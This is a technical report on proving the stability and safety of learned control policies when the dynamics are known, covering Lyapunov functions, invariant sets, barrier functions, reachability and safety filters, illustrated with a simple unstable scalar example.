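# Control-theoretic safety guarantees for learned policies with known dynamics

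## Policies, dynamics, stability and safety

A control-theoretic safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system under automatic control will stay near a target state, or that it will never enter a state its designers have ruled out. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, has supplied such proofs for more than a century, mostly for controllers that engineers designed by hand. Many controllers are now produced by machine learning. Nobody can tell from a neural network's weights what it will do in every situation, so the usual way to gain confidence in one is to run it many times. A proof is an alternative to this testing, and it works for learned controllers as well as hand-designed ones, provided there is an accurate description of how the system responds to the controller's actions.

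Research on safety guarantees for learned policies draws on control theory and reinforcement learning. According to *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), control theory has usually started from a given model and derived guarantees for known operating conditions. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, has usually started from data. It adapts well to new settings but gives up formal guarantees.

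### The parts of a control problem

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that balances on two wheels, a Segway whose electronics were all replaced so that a computer can drive it. The robot's *state* is the list of numbers that affect what happens next, in this case its forward speed, its angle of lean and how fast that angle is changing. The *action* is the voltage that the computer sends to the motors, between −15 and +15 volts. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the computer observes of the state to an action, and it is *learned* when a program has fitted the rule to data.

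The *dynamics* are the transition function, which gives the next state from the current state and the action:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the action, and $w_k$ is the *disturbance*, which is anything that moves the state besides the modelled effect of the action, such as a gust of wind or the kick that the Segway received in one of the experiments. If the next state is partly random, the dynamics give the probabilities of the possible next states. Much of the control literature uses differential equations in continuous time, but the step-by-step form better fits a computer that reads its sensors and sets its voltages at intervals.

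When the policy $\pi$ determines the action, the system and the policy together form the *closed loop*, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi(x_k), w_k)$. Stability and safety are properties of the closed loop rather than of the system alone, because the same Segway can stay upright under one policy and fall over under another.

A *trajectory* is one recorded run of states and actions, and its *horizon* is the number of steps in it. *Historical data* are trajectories recorded before the new policy went into use, either under earlier policies or while an expert was at the controls. Comparing them with the model reveals *model error*, the difference between the next state the model predicts and the one that occurs. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses the common method of treating model error as part of the disturbance $w$. This works as long as there is a known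 bound on the error.

### A system small enough to compute by hand

The Segway has three state variables and awkward physics. A system with a single number for its state shows most of the same behaviour:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad |u_k| \le 1, \qquad |w_k| \le 0.1$$

We can think of $x$ as a rough measure of lean. It must satisfy $|x_k| \le 5$ at every step, and the target is $x = 0$. Without control, the lean grows by a fifth at each step. The motor can push it back by at most 1, and the floor is slightly uneven.

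Without control, this system is unstable. If $u$ and $w$ are zero and the state starts at $x = 1$, it goes to 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and so on, reaching 5.16 at the ninth step. Starting closer to the target only delays the failure; from 0.1, the state crosses the limit at step 22. Even from exactly zero, a constant disturbance of $w = 0.1$ pushes the state past 5 at step 14.

### Stability and safety

A closed loop is *stable* around a target if a system that starts near the target stays near it. Formally, if the target is zero, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that $\|x_0\| < \delta$ implies $\|x_k\| < \varepsilon$ at all later steps. *Asymptotic stability* also requires that $x_k$ tends to zero. *Safety* here means only that, from a given start, the closed loop never enters a set of forbidden states under any disturbance within the bounds.

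Ames and colleagues trace this use of "safety" to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs. A safety property means that bad things never happen, while a liveness property, such as returning to a target, means that good things eventually happen. The two are easy to confuse because a well-behaved machine usually has both.

A policy can be safe without being stable. Suppose the policy in the running example does nothing while $|x| \le 3$ and pushes back with full force beyond that. Starting from 0.1 with no disturbance, the state drifts outwards for 19 steps, passes 3 and is pushed back, then keeps moving between 2.6 and 3.6. It stays well within the limit of 5 but never returns to zero, because any deviation from zero, however small, grows until the policy intervenes. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*,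 treat this as a practical problem for driver assistance. Keeping the car within its constraints may be enough while engineers are only collecting data, but lane keeping also requires the car to settle on its reference path, which enforcing constraints alone does not guarantee.

A policy can be stable without being safe. Near the target and without the disturbance, the policy $u = -2x$ gives the closed loop $x_{k+1} = -0.8\,x_k$. From 0.4, the state moves to −0.32, then 0.256, then −0.205, and converges to zero. If there is a wall at −0.3, the state crosses it on the first step. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) describes this behaviour as typical of systems that oscillate. It can also happen with textbook controllers. In a simulation in *Universal Formula Families for Safe Stabilization of Single-Input Nonlinear Systems* (2026), a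 standard stabilising formula drove the state out of the permitted region, while controllers designed for both stability and safety reached the same target without leaving it.

### Certificates

Checking stability or safety directly would require following infinitely many trajectories forever. A *certificate* avoids this. It is a function or set that proves stability or safety if it meets certain conditions, which can be checked using only a single step of the dynamics.

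For stability the usual certificate is a *Lyapunov function*, a function $V$ of the state that behaves like energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and it grows with distance from the target. (Technically, $V$ has to lie between two increasing functions of $\|x\|$ that are both zero at zero.) If

$$V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) \le 0$$

at every state in some region around the target, the target is stable. If the difference is at most $-\alpha(\|x_k\|)$, where $\alpha$ is another continuous, increasing function that starts at zero and grows without bound, the target is asymptotically stable. The intuition, in the words of Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, is that of a generalised energy: a system that keeps losing it must eventually come to rest.

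With the policy $u = -0.7x$, the closed loop in the running example is $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + w_k$. Without the disturbance, $V(x) = x^2$ changes by $0.25x^2 - x^2 = -0.75x^2$ at each step, which is negative everywhere except at the target. So the target is asymptotically stable, and we can prove this without running the system. However, the policy commands more than the actuator allows once $|x|$ exceeds about 1.43, so this certificate covers starting states with $|x|$ up to, say, 1.4, but not the whole range up to 5.

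With the disturbance included again, the state may not converge exactly to the target. Since $|x_{k+1}| \le 0.5|x_k| + 0.1$, it approaches the band $|x| \le 0.2$ and can keep fluctuating inside it. Under the general argument, $V$ can rise by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance, and the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target whose width also depends on that size. The same closed loop also has *incremental stability*, meaning that its trajectories converge towards each other. Under identical disturbances, the gap between any two runs that start in this range halves at every step.

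The certificate for safety is an *invariant set*, a set $S$ of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside:

$$x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, \pi(x), w) \in S \quad \text{for every permitted } w$$

If $S$ contains the starting state and no forbidden state, the system is safe. No step from a state in $S$ leaves $S$, so by induction the system never leaves, and checking a single step covers an unlimited horizon. For the lazy policy, the interval from −3.7 to 3.7 works as $S$. From any state within 3 of zero, where the policy does nothing, the next state is at most $1.2 \times 3 + 0.1 = 3.7$ in size. From a state between 3 and 3.7, the policy applies the full push, and the next state lies between 2.5 and 3.54. The same argument covers negative states by symmetry. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published the continuous-time version of this condition in the 1940s, and later mathematicians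 rediscovered it more than once.

A Lyapunov function automatically provides invariant sets. If $V$ never rises, then a system that starts with $V(x) \le c$ keeps $V(x) \le c$, so every such set within the region of the proof is invariant. Stability still does not imply safety, because these sets can contain forbidden states. In the example with the wall at −0.3, the function $V = x^2$ gives invariant intervals that are symmetric around zero. The smallest one that contains the start at 0.4 also contains −0.4, which is behind the wall. A start at 0.25 is safe because the interval from −0.25 to 0.25 is invariant and does not reach the wall.

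### Why meeting the constraint now is not enough

Whether a car one metre from a wall is safe depends on its speed. With a braking deceleration $a$ and a distance $d$, the highest speed from which it can still stop is $\sqrt{2ad}$. For hard braking on a dry road, at 8 m/s², that is 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h. Above that speed, braking can no longer prevent the collision. On ice, with perhaps 1 m/s² of braking, the limit is about 5 km/h. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour to distinguish the *constraint set*, the states that currently break no rule, from the *safe set*, the states from which the system can continue to break none. Roboticists call states in the constraint set but outside the safe set *inevitable collision states*. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based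 Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, points out that whether a state is one of these depends on the robot's speed and heading, its dynamics and the limits of its actuators, which a map of distances to obstacles does not include.

The running example has such states too. At $x = 4.9$ the requirement $|x| \le 5$ holds. But even under the strongest permitted push, $u = -1$, a constant outward disturbance of 0.1 moves the state to 4.98 and then to 5.08, so no policy could have kept it within the limit. With no disturbance, the same push slowly brings the state back, to 4.88 and then 4.86. Whether 4.9 is a safe state therefore depends on whether we assume that $w$ can reach 0.1 or that it is always zero.

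A designer therefore needs a set from which *some* permitted action always keeps the state inside. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition, under which a set is *control-invariant* if some policy makes it invariant without exceeding the actuator limits. The largest such set inside the constraint set contains every state from which the system can be kept within the constraints, and computing it is hard for nonlinear systems with limited actions.

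Once a designer has such a set, a *safety filter* can enforce it. The filter passes a policy's action if it is provably safe and otherwise changes it, as little as possible in most designs. The action can come from a neural network or a person. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 went into a dive. Its automatic ground-collision system, which Hobbs and colleagues count among such filters, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The experimenters limited the Segway to 15 degrees of lean and then deliberately commanded larger angles. The robot stayed within the limit only with the filter on. The filter also kept it upright after a kick that toppled it when the filter was off.

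### A proof from a model and a bound from trials

The other way to argue that a policy is safe is to run it and count failures. If it fails in a fraction $p$ of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robotics, gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 runs without failure and 5.8% after 50. Demonstrating a very low failure rate therefore takes a very large number of runs.

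Such a bound holds only under the conditions of the trials. In the running example, suppose the policy does nothing and each trial starts within 0.1 of the target and lasts ten steps. Even if every disturbance pushes outwards, the state gets no further than about 3.2, so the policy passes every trial, however many are run. Yet with random disturbances it is practically certain to break the limit eventually. The statistics are correct, but the trials are too short to show this failure. A change of floor or payload can also invalidate a bound, and robot trials that share an operator or a set-up may violate its assumption of independence.

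A proof from a model covers every start in the certified set, every disturbance within the bound and every later step, including combinations that a tester might not think of. But it applies only to the equation. If the real system departs from the equation by more than $w$ allows for, the proof will not reveal the problem, whereas a trial on the real machine might. Tests in a simulator have both weaknesses, because they sample only some conditions and also rely on a model. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) stresses the first of these limitations.

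Safety claims also vary in strength, and Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels. At the strongest level, the constraints hold at every step. At the next, they hold with at least a stated probability. At the weakest, the method only encourages the policy to respect them, for instance through a penalty. A stated probability can come from a theorem or from trials. If it comes from a theorem, it depends on how the model describes chance, so errors in the model carry over to it.

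Someone who knows the dynamics can work out what a policy will do in states that nobody has ever visited, so this knowledge replaces data that would otherwise have to come from running the system, and sometimes crashing it. In Schoellig and colleagues' comparison of methods, model-free reinforcement learning is at the other extreme. It needs almost no prior knowledge of the dynamics, but it needs a lot of data and provides no guarantee of its own. A safety proof based on known dynamics can be no better than the knowledge behind it. If the true growth factor in the running example were 1.4 instead of 1.2, the lazy policy would still wait until the state passed 3 before pushing back, but the full push could no longer hold a state beyond 3, even with the most favourable disturbance. Every run that drifted that far would end outside the limit, even though the algebra in the policy's safety proof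 is correct.

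## Conditions to check before relying on the model

Before working through the algebra of a safety proof, an engineer can check six things about the system: how well its dynamics are known, whether the sensors reveal the whole state, whether a computer can test for the forbidden states, whether the actuators are strong enough, whether the system starts in a safe state, and whether the computation finishes within one time step. The dynamics come first because how well they are known determines the strongest guarantee available, and a failure on any later check can only weaken that guarantee.

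### What "known" dynamics can mean

If the equation is exact, the guarantee can hold with certainty. In the running example, $w$ would always be zero, and the full push could then keep any state within the limit from exceeding it, since $1.2 \times 5 - 1 = 5$. Exactness is realistic for systems that people have defined, such as a board game or software, where the rule book or source code provides the evidence. No measurement can establish it for a physical machine.

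A realistic model of a machine combines an equation with a disturbance that never exceeds a stated size, and the guarantee then covers the worst case within that bound. Brunke and colleagues describe robust control as looking for a single controller that copes with every disturbance inside a bound fixed in advance. With $|w| \le 0.1$, the full push can hold states only up to 4.5, because $1.2 \times 4.5 - 1 + 0.1 = 4.5$. The bound needs its own evidence, from physics or from recorded model errors. If even one disturbance of 0.2 occurs at 4.5, the state moves to 4.6 and the proof no longer applies, though the system may still recover if the next disturbances are mild.

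Sometimes engineers know how likely each size of disturbance is but cannot give a maximum, as with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system exposed to such noise will leave any bounded set with probability 1 if it runs forever, because a large enough disturbance eventually arrives. Any guarantee must therefore be a probability of staying safe over a stated period. At ten steps a second, a one-in-a-million risk per step becomes a 58% risk over a day. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) gives an extreme example where even the best action leaves a 30% chance of failure at every step, so the chance of lasting ten steps is below 3%.

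Cosner and colleagues' theorem turns a one-step condition into a bound over $K$ steps. Let $h$ be a function of the state that is at least zero in the safe set, negative outside it and never above $M$. Suppose that under the policy the expected next value of $h$ is always at least $\alpha h(x) + \delta$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and $\delta$ between 0 and $M(1-\alpha)$. Then

$$P(\text{exit within } K \text{ steps}) \le 1 - \frac{h(x_0)}{M}\left(\frac{M\alpha + \delta}{M}\right)^K$$

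If the running example has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the policy $u = -0.7x$ with no actuator limit, and $h = 25 - x^2$, then $M = 25$, $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\delta = 18.74$. When the state starts at zero, the bound is $1 - 0.9996^K$, which is 4% after 100 steps and 33% after 1,000. The true probability is practically zero, since the state limit is more than 40 standard deviations away. The bound is correct but very loose, and a better choice of $h$ would tighten it.

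A claim of certain safety under unbounded noise should arouse suspicion. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) disproves a 2021 theorem that several later papers had relied on. According to the theorem, a noisy system that meets a certain one-step condition stays safe forever with probability one. The counterexample is a state that moves purely at random and is unsafe when negative. It meets the condition at every safe state but eventually goes negative. The paper also proves a corrected version of the theorem, but where the noise persists up to the boundary of the safe set, this version requires a corrective push that grows without limit as the state approaches the boundary, which no actuator can supply.

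A simulator that engineers can run but not analyse gives the weakest kind of knowledge of the dynamics and permits only statistical guarantees. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) considers buyers who receive a policy as a sealed program, for example to control the antennas of a mobile network. It counts a run as failed if the run breaks a safety limit or does not complete the task, so a policy cannot look safe by ending its runs early. Certifying a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fails and 77 if one does. A fresh reset before each run keeps the runs independent.

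If the dynamics and the distribution of the disturbances are both unknown, samples alone generally cannot support a guarantee over many steps, according to Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*. Their method instead shows, with a stated confidence, that from all but a small fraction of the states in the safe set, the system has a high probability of still being in the set one step later. A guarantee over more steps requires extra knowledge, such as a limit on how sharply the system's response can differ between neighbouring states. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses constants of this kind to bound the gap between a simulator and an equation over the whole state space. Worst-case methods can then be used, but the bound itself has a stated probability of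 being wrong.

### Measuring the state

So far, this report has assumed that the policy receives the true state at every step. Real sensors usually measure only part of the state, with noise, so software has to estimate the rest. A robot's joint encoders, for example, measure angles, and software estimates the speeds by filtering successive readings. Brunke and colleagues leave this estimation problem out of their survey. Estimation matters because a controller that is very robust when it acts on the true state can be very fragile when it acts on an estimate.

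The classic demonstration concerns linear systems and controllers that minimise a quadratic cost, a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared actions. If the controller receives the full state, the optimal design is the *linear quadratic regulator*. In continuous time it has a guaranteed margin, because the closed loop stays stable at any actuator strength above half of what the model assumes. If only noisy measurements are available, the optimal design is the *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) controller, in which a Kalman filter estimates the state from the measurements and the model, and the same regulator acts on the estimate. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) resolved an open question by showing that this controller has no guaranteed margin.

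Doyle's counterexample is an unstable system with two state variables, one of them measured. Let $m$ be the actuator's true strength divided by its modelled strength. The filter uses $m = 1$. Let $q$ be the weight on deviations in the cost and $\sigma$ the intensity of the disturbance, and define $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$ and $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$. The closed loop can be stable only if

$$d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)df > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + (1-m)df > 0$$

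The second inequality requires $m < 1 + 1/(df)$. An actuator 6% stronger than modelled is enough to destabilise the system when $q = \sigma = 1$, and an excess of 0.09% is enough when both are 1,000. The first inequality gives a lower limit on $m$, which also approaches 1 as $q$ and $\sigma$ grow. The system can become unstable because the filter predicts each state using the modelled effect of the action. If the true effect differs, the estimate is wrong, and the controller's response to it can make the error grow.

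Learning the policy from data does not avoid this. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, converted Doyle's example to discrete time. The optimal controller kept the system stable only if the actuator had between 98.02% and 100.07% of its modelled strength. They then searched for a policy by gradient ascent on the reward, as a reinforcement learning program might, from 30,000 random starting points. The best policy performed 8.3% worse than the optimum and kept the system stable for actuator strengths between 96.33% and 101.09% of the modelled value. Since they calculated the rewards and gradients exactly instead of estimating them from runs, a shortage of data cannot explain the fragility. Randomly perturbing the actions during training widened the margins but somewhat reduced performance.

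Doyle ruled out a margin that every such controller shares, but a particular controller may still be robust. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) gives a formula for how much mismatch a given design tolerates. Engineers in the 1980s also developed ways to restore the lost margins, and *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) traces their history. The evidence to ask for is therefore a margin calculated with the estimator in the loop. For safety, a bound on the estimation error also helps. The filter in *GUARDIAN* (2026), designed for perception systems under attack, considers every state consistent with the measurement and chooses an action that is safe whichever of them is the true state. Without a margin or an error bound, the proof covers a system whose state is visible, not the real machine.

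### Forbidden states and actuator strength

A proof also needs a precise statement of what to avoid. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) distinguishes *explicit* constraints, which a computer can evaluate with a formula, from *implicit* ones, which are too complicated to write down, so a program has to learn to recognise violations. A limit on a joint angle is explicit, while "do not damage the fruit" is probably implicit. If the test for violations is learned, the proof covers only the states that the test labels as forbidden, so the system can still enter a forbidden state that the test misses.

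Some constraints that seem to depend on a whole history can still be expressed as a set of forbidden states. In one of Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez's examples, an electric car must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. If the designer adds the remaining charge to the state, the forbidden set is every state with no charge left.

The actuators have to be strong enough at the edge of the proposed safe set, where the disturbance does the most harm. In the running example, a motor with maximum push $u_{\max}$ can hold states up to $(u_{\max} - 0.1)/0.2$. This limit is 4.5 at full strength but only 2 if the motor loses half its force. The designer should therefore measure $u_{\max}$ with a low battery and a hot motor, since a data sheet may describe better conditions. If the actuators are too weak at some state in the set, a safety filter has no safe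 action to choose there, and the designer has to shrink the set or fit a stronger motor.

### A safe start and an answer in time

The proof that a system stays in an invariant set is by induction, so it holds only if the system starts inside the set. In the running example, it does not cover a start at 4.7. Engineers should check the starting state at switch-on and after every reset or handover from a human operator. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026), the guarantee for all later steps depends on the filter passing the first action unchanged, which it does only when it has found a safe continuation. If the backup plan is to brake, the planning horizon must also be longer than the stopping time. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds to stop, so with 0.1-second steps the filter must look more than 25 steps ahead.

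A late action responds to an old state, which can make the closed loop unstable. The policy $u = -0.7x$ halves the state at every step if it acts on the current measurement. If the measurement is one step old, the state oscillates but still converges. If it is two steps old, the oscillations grow by about 6% per step and the closed loop is unstable. Missing a deadline can also break a safety limit. If the motor idles for one step when the state is 4.5, the next state can be 5.5.

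*Physical AI* recommends measuring how often the total delay from sensor to actuator exceeds the physical deadline under realistic load, since rare long delays can cause failures even when the average delay is low. Designers can make the deadline easier to meet by doing the heavy calculations in advance. Derajić's filter checks the state 200 times a second, which leaves 5 milliseconds per check, but preparing the training targets for a system with four state variables took 16.3 hours.

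### When a hard guarantee is unavailable

Many systems fail at least one of these checks and still go into use. In reinforcement learning the usual fallback is a limit on expected violations. The designer chooses a cost $c(x,u)$, for example 1 for every step in a forbidden state and 0 otherwise, and requires

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} c(x_k, u_k)\right] \le d$$

A decision problem with such a limit is called a *constrained Markov decision process*. The protection it offers depends on $d$. With $d = 0.01$, at most one run in a hundred can contain a violation, because each such run adds at least 1 to the total. With $d = 5$, the policy may break the rule five times in every run, or 500 times in one run out of a hundred. Some versions also discount later costs, so with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez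 also describe a constraint on the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold, which can rule out rare disastrous runs that a limit on the average permits.

Someone still has to show that the policy stays within the limit. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) describes a test for deciding whether to promote a policy from simulation to real use. The test adds production trajectories in batches and recalculates an upper bound on the expected cost after each batch. The policy passes once this bound, plus an allowance for costs beyond the horizon, is within the limit. Under the test's assumptions, the chance of approving a policy that exceeds the limit stays below a chosen level despite the repeated checks.

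*Soft constraints* are weaker still. They relax the hard constraint $g(x,u) \le 0$ to $g(x,u) \le \varepsilon$ and add a penalty $\lambda_1\|\varepsilon\|_1 + \lambda_2\|\varepsilon\|_2^2$ to the objective. Suppose a controller plans two steps ahead from 4.9 in the running example and assumes the worst disturbance. With a hard limit of 5, it finds no solution and returns no action. With a soft limit and a heavy penalty, it applies the full push and allows an overshoot of 0.08. Schoellig and colleagues explain that if $\lambda_1$ is large enough, the soft version of a convex problem gives the same answer as the hard version whenever the hard version has a solution. The squared term alone would not achieve this, because it barely penalizes very small violations.

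### A caged robot arm and a recommender system

An industrial arm working behind a fence comes close to meeting all six conditions, while a video recommendation system comfortably meets only one.

| Condition | Robot arm in a cage | Recommender system |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Equations of motion, with a bound on the payload | No reliable equation for how a person's tastes and mood change |
| State | Encoders measure the joint angles | Clicks and viewing times give indirect hints |
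| Forbidden states | Limits on angle, speed and position | No agreed formula for "harmed by what they watched" |
| Actuators | Motors with measured torque | Suggestions that the viewer can ignore |
| Start | At rest in a known position | The viewer may already be in a bad state |
| Timing | A fixed control cycle that engineers can test | Fast enough, since people change slowly |

The arm's guarantee depends on the fence keeping people out. If someone walks in, the model no longer describes everything that moves, so fenced robot cells commonly have a gate switch that stops the arm. The recommender's designers can limit the expected number of recommendations that reviewers judge harmful, or penalise them in the objective, and can test a new policy on a sample of users. Those measures restrict what the system shows but do not guarantee anything about what happens to the viewer.

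## Computing the safe states and certifying a policy

Once a system has passed these checks, the designer has to find the states from which some permitted action always keeps the system safe, and then show that the policy chooses such an action in each of them. The first result does not imply the second. In the running example, a full push can hold the state at 4.5, but if the policy does nothing there, the state can no longer be kept safe after the next step.

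### Working backwards from the forbidden states

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* finds the safe states by elimination. It starts with the forbidden states and adds every state from which the disturbance can force the system into them in one step, whatever the controller does. It then repeats this with the enlarged set until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the largest safe set.

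In the running example the forbidden states are those with $|x| > 5$. Under the full push and the worst disturbance, a state of size $|x|$ moves to $1.2|x| - 1 + 0.1$. To end up within some limit $r$, it therefore has to start within $(r + 0.9)/1.2$. Starting from $r = 5$, successive rounds give 4.917, 4.847, 4.789 and so on, or $4.5 + 0.5/1.2^k$ after $k$ rounds. The limit is 4.5, the largest $r$ that satisfies

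$$1.2r - 1 + 0.1 \le r$$

From any start beyond 4.5, the worst disturbance can eventually push the state past 5. From 4.6, this takes nine steps.

These sets shrink towards the true safe set from outside, so stopping the calculation early can leave unsafe states in the result. After five rounds the set still includes 4.7. A system starting there stays safe for five steps but can reach 5.1 on the sixth. If the sets were still changing when the calculation stopped, the guarantee covers only a fixed horizon.

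Most systems have no formula like this one, so a computer stores a number for each state instead. Let $h(x)$ be positive at permitted states and negative at forbidden ones, for example $5 - |x|$. The *value function* $V(x)$ is the lowest level that $h$ ever reaches from $x$, under the best actions and the worst disturbances. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives its equation for a system without disturbances. With a worst-case disturbance added, it becomes

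$$V(x) = \min\Big\{h(x),\; \max_u \min_w V\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\}$$

The computer begins with $V = h$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. States with $V < 0$ are the ones that no policy can save. In continuous time the same idea becomes a partial differential equation,

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_w \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,w) = 0,$$

which a solver integrates backwards in time from $V = h$. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, also prevent $V$ from rising between one step of the calculation and the next, so a state that the solver has marked as lost stays lost.

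### What a grid costs

The usual way to store $V$ is on a grid. A grid with 100 points per state variable has 10,000 points in two dimensions, 100 million in four and a trillion in six. At four bytes per point, the six-dimensional grid takes 4 terabytes, and the solver has to update every point many times.

Faster hardware has made small problems much easier. According to Weekly and Bayen, earlier users typically needed minutes to hours for each case and then treated the result as a fixed lookup table. Their solver runs on a single workstation graphics card and recomputes the safe set of a standard three-variable pursuit problem 112 times a second. A four-variable problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per dimension but 220 milliseconds with 51, which is too slow for their target of 30 updates a second. They acknowledge that their solver reduces only the constant factors and that the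 exponential growth remains.

A coarse grid also locates the boundary less precisely. If 31 points covered the running example from −5 to 5, they would be a third of a unit apart, and the true boundary at 4.5 would fall between the points at 4.33 and 4.67. The cautious choice is to treat that whole cell as unsafe.

A neural network can replace the grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. But an accurate approximation can still be positive at a few states where the true value is negative, so it is only a candidate certificate until someone verifies it.

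### Checking a policy against the set

Suppose the finished policy in the running example is $u = -0.7x$, clipped to stay within ±1. Up to $|x| = 1.43$ the clipping has no effect, and the next state is at most $0.5|x| + 0.1$ in size, or about 0.81. Between 1.43 and 4.5 the policy applies the full push, and the next state is at most $1.2 \times 4.5 - 0.9 = 4.5$ in size. So from any state in the largest safe set, the policy keeps the system in that set.

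It also brings the state back from any start below 4.5, because the full push is stronger than the disturbance there and the distance from the edge grows by at least a fifth at every step. From 4.4, even a constant outward disturbance delays the return to the unclipped range by only 19 steps. The state then settles within $|x| \le 0.2$, just as it does without the clipping. From exactly 4.5, a constant disturbance of 0.1 can hold the state in place forever, though it remains safe.

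By contrast, the policy $u = -0.2x$ fails. It cancels the natural growth exactly but does not counter the disturbance, which can therefore move the state outwards by 0.1 at every step.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* is a certificate that avoids calculating the largest safe set. The designer proposes a function $b$ that is negative at every forbidden state and tries to show that the system can stay where $b \ge 0$. In discrete time, Schoellig and colleagues write the condition as

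$$b\big(f(x,u)\big) - b(x) \ge -\alpha\big(b(x)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a continuous, increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$ and $\alpha(r) \le r$. A common choice is $\alpha(b) = \gamma b$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The inequality then allows $b$ to lose at most a fraction $\gamma$ of its value in one step, so it can approach zero but never cross it. If there is a disturbance, the inequality has to hold for every permitted $w$.

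For $b$ to be valid, at every state where $b \ge 0$ at least one permitted action must satisfy the inequality. To certify a particular policy, the designer has to check that the action the policy takes at each of these states satisfies it.

In the running example, $b = 4.5 - |x|$ works. Near the edge, the full push makes $b$ at least 1.2 times as large, even in the worst case. The clipped policy satisfies the inequality everywhere with $\gamma = 0.1$. The lazy policy, which waits until $|x|$ exceeds 3, can go from $b = 1.5$ to $b = 0.8$ in one step, so it satisfies the inequality with $\gamma = 0.5$ but not with $\gamma = 0.1$. It is safe even though it fails the test with $\gamma = 0.1$. A smaller $\gamma$ requires a more gradual approach to the boundary, and a policy that fails the test for one choice of $b$ and $\gamma$ may pass it for another.

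The obvious candidate, $b = 5 - |x|$, is not valid, because at $|x| = 5$ the state can reach 5.1 even under the full push. The function $b = 3 - |x|$ is valid but certifies a smaller set. A barrier function is easier to obtain than a value function, but the set it certifies is generally smaller than the largest possible one. There is also no general method for constructing one for a nonlinear system.

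The continuous-time condition has a practical advantage. For systems of the form $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, which include many robots and vehicles, it reads

$$\nabla b(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\big(b(x)\big)$$

Because the left-hand side is linear in $u$, finding the smallest action that satisfies the inequality is a *quadratic program*, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. If the permitted actions form a box, checking that a suitable action exists only requires testing the box's corners, of which there are four for two motors. Sign conventions differ between papers. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines the safe set by $h \le 0$ and reverses the inequality.

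### Finding a Lyapunov function

If the system must also return to a target, the designer needs a Lyapunov function. For a linear closed loop $x_{k+1} = Ax_k$ this is a routine calculation. The designer picks a positive definite matrix $Q$ and solves

$$A^\top P A - P = -Q$$

for $P$. The loop is asymptotically stable exactly when the solution is positive definite, and $V = x^\top P x$ is then the certificate. For the unclipped policy in the running example, $A = 0.5$, so $Q = 1$ gives $P = 4/3$.

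For polynomial dynamics, designers can use *sum-of-squares programming*. A polynomial that is a sum of squares is never negative, so an optimiser searches for coefficients that put both $V$ and its rate of decrease in that form. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that the method generally requires the dynamics, the control inputs and the certificate all to be polynomials, and that someone has to choose which powers of the variables to include.

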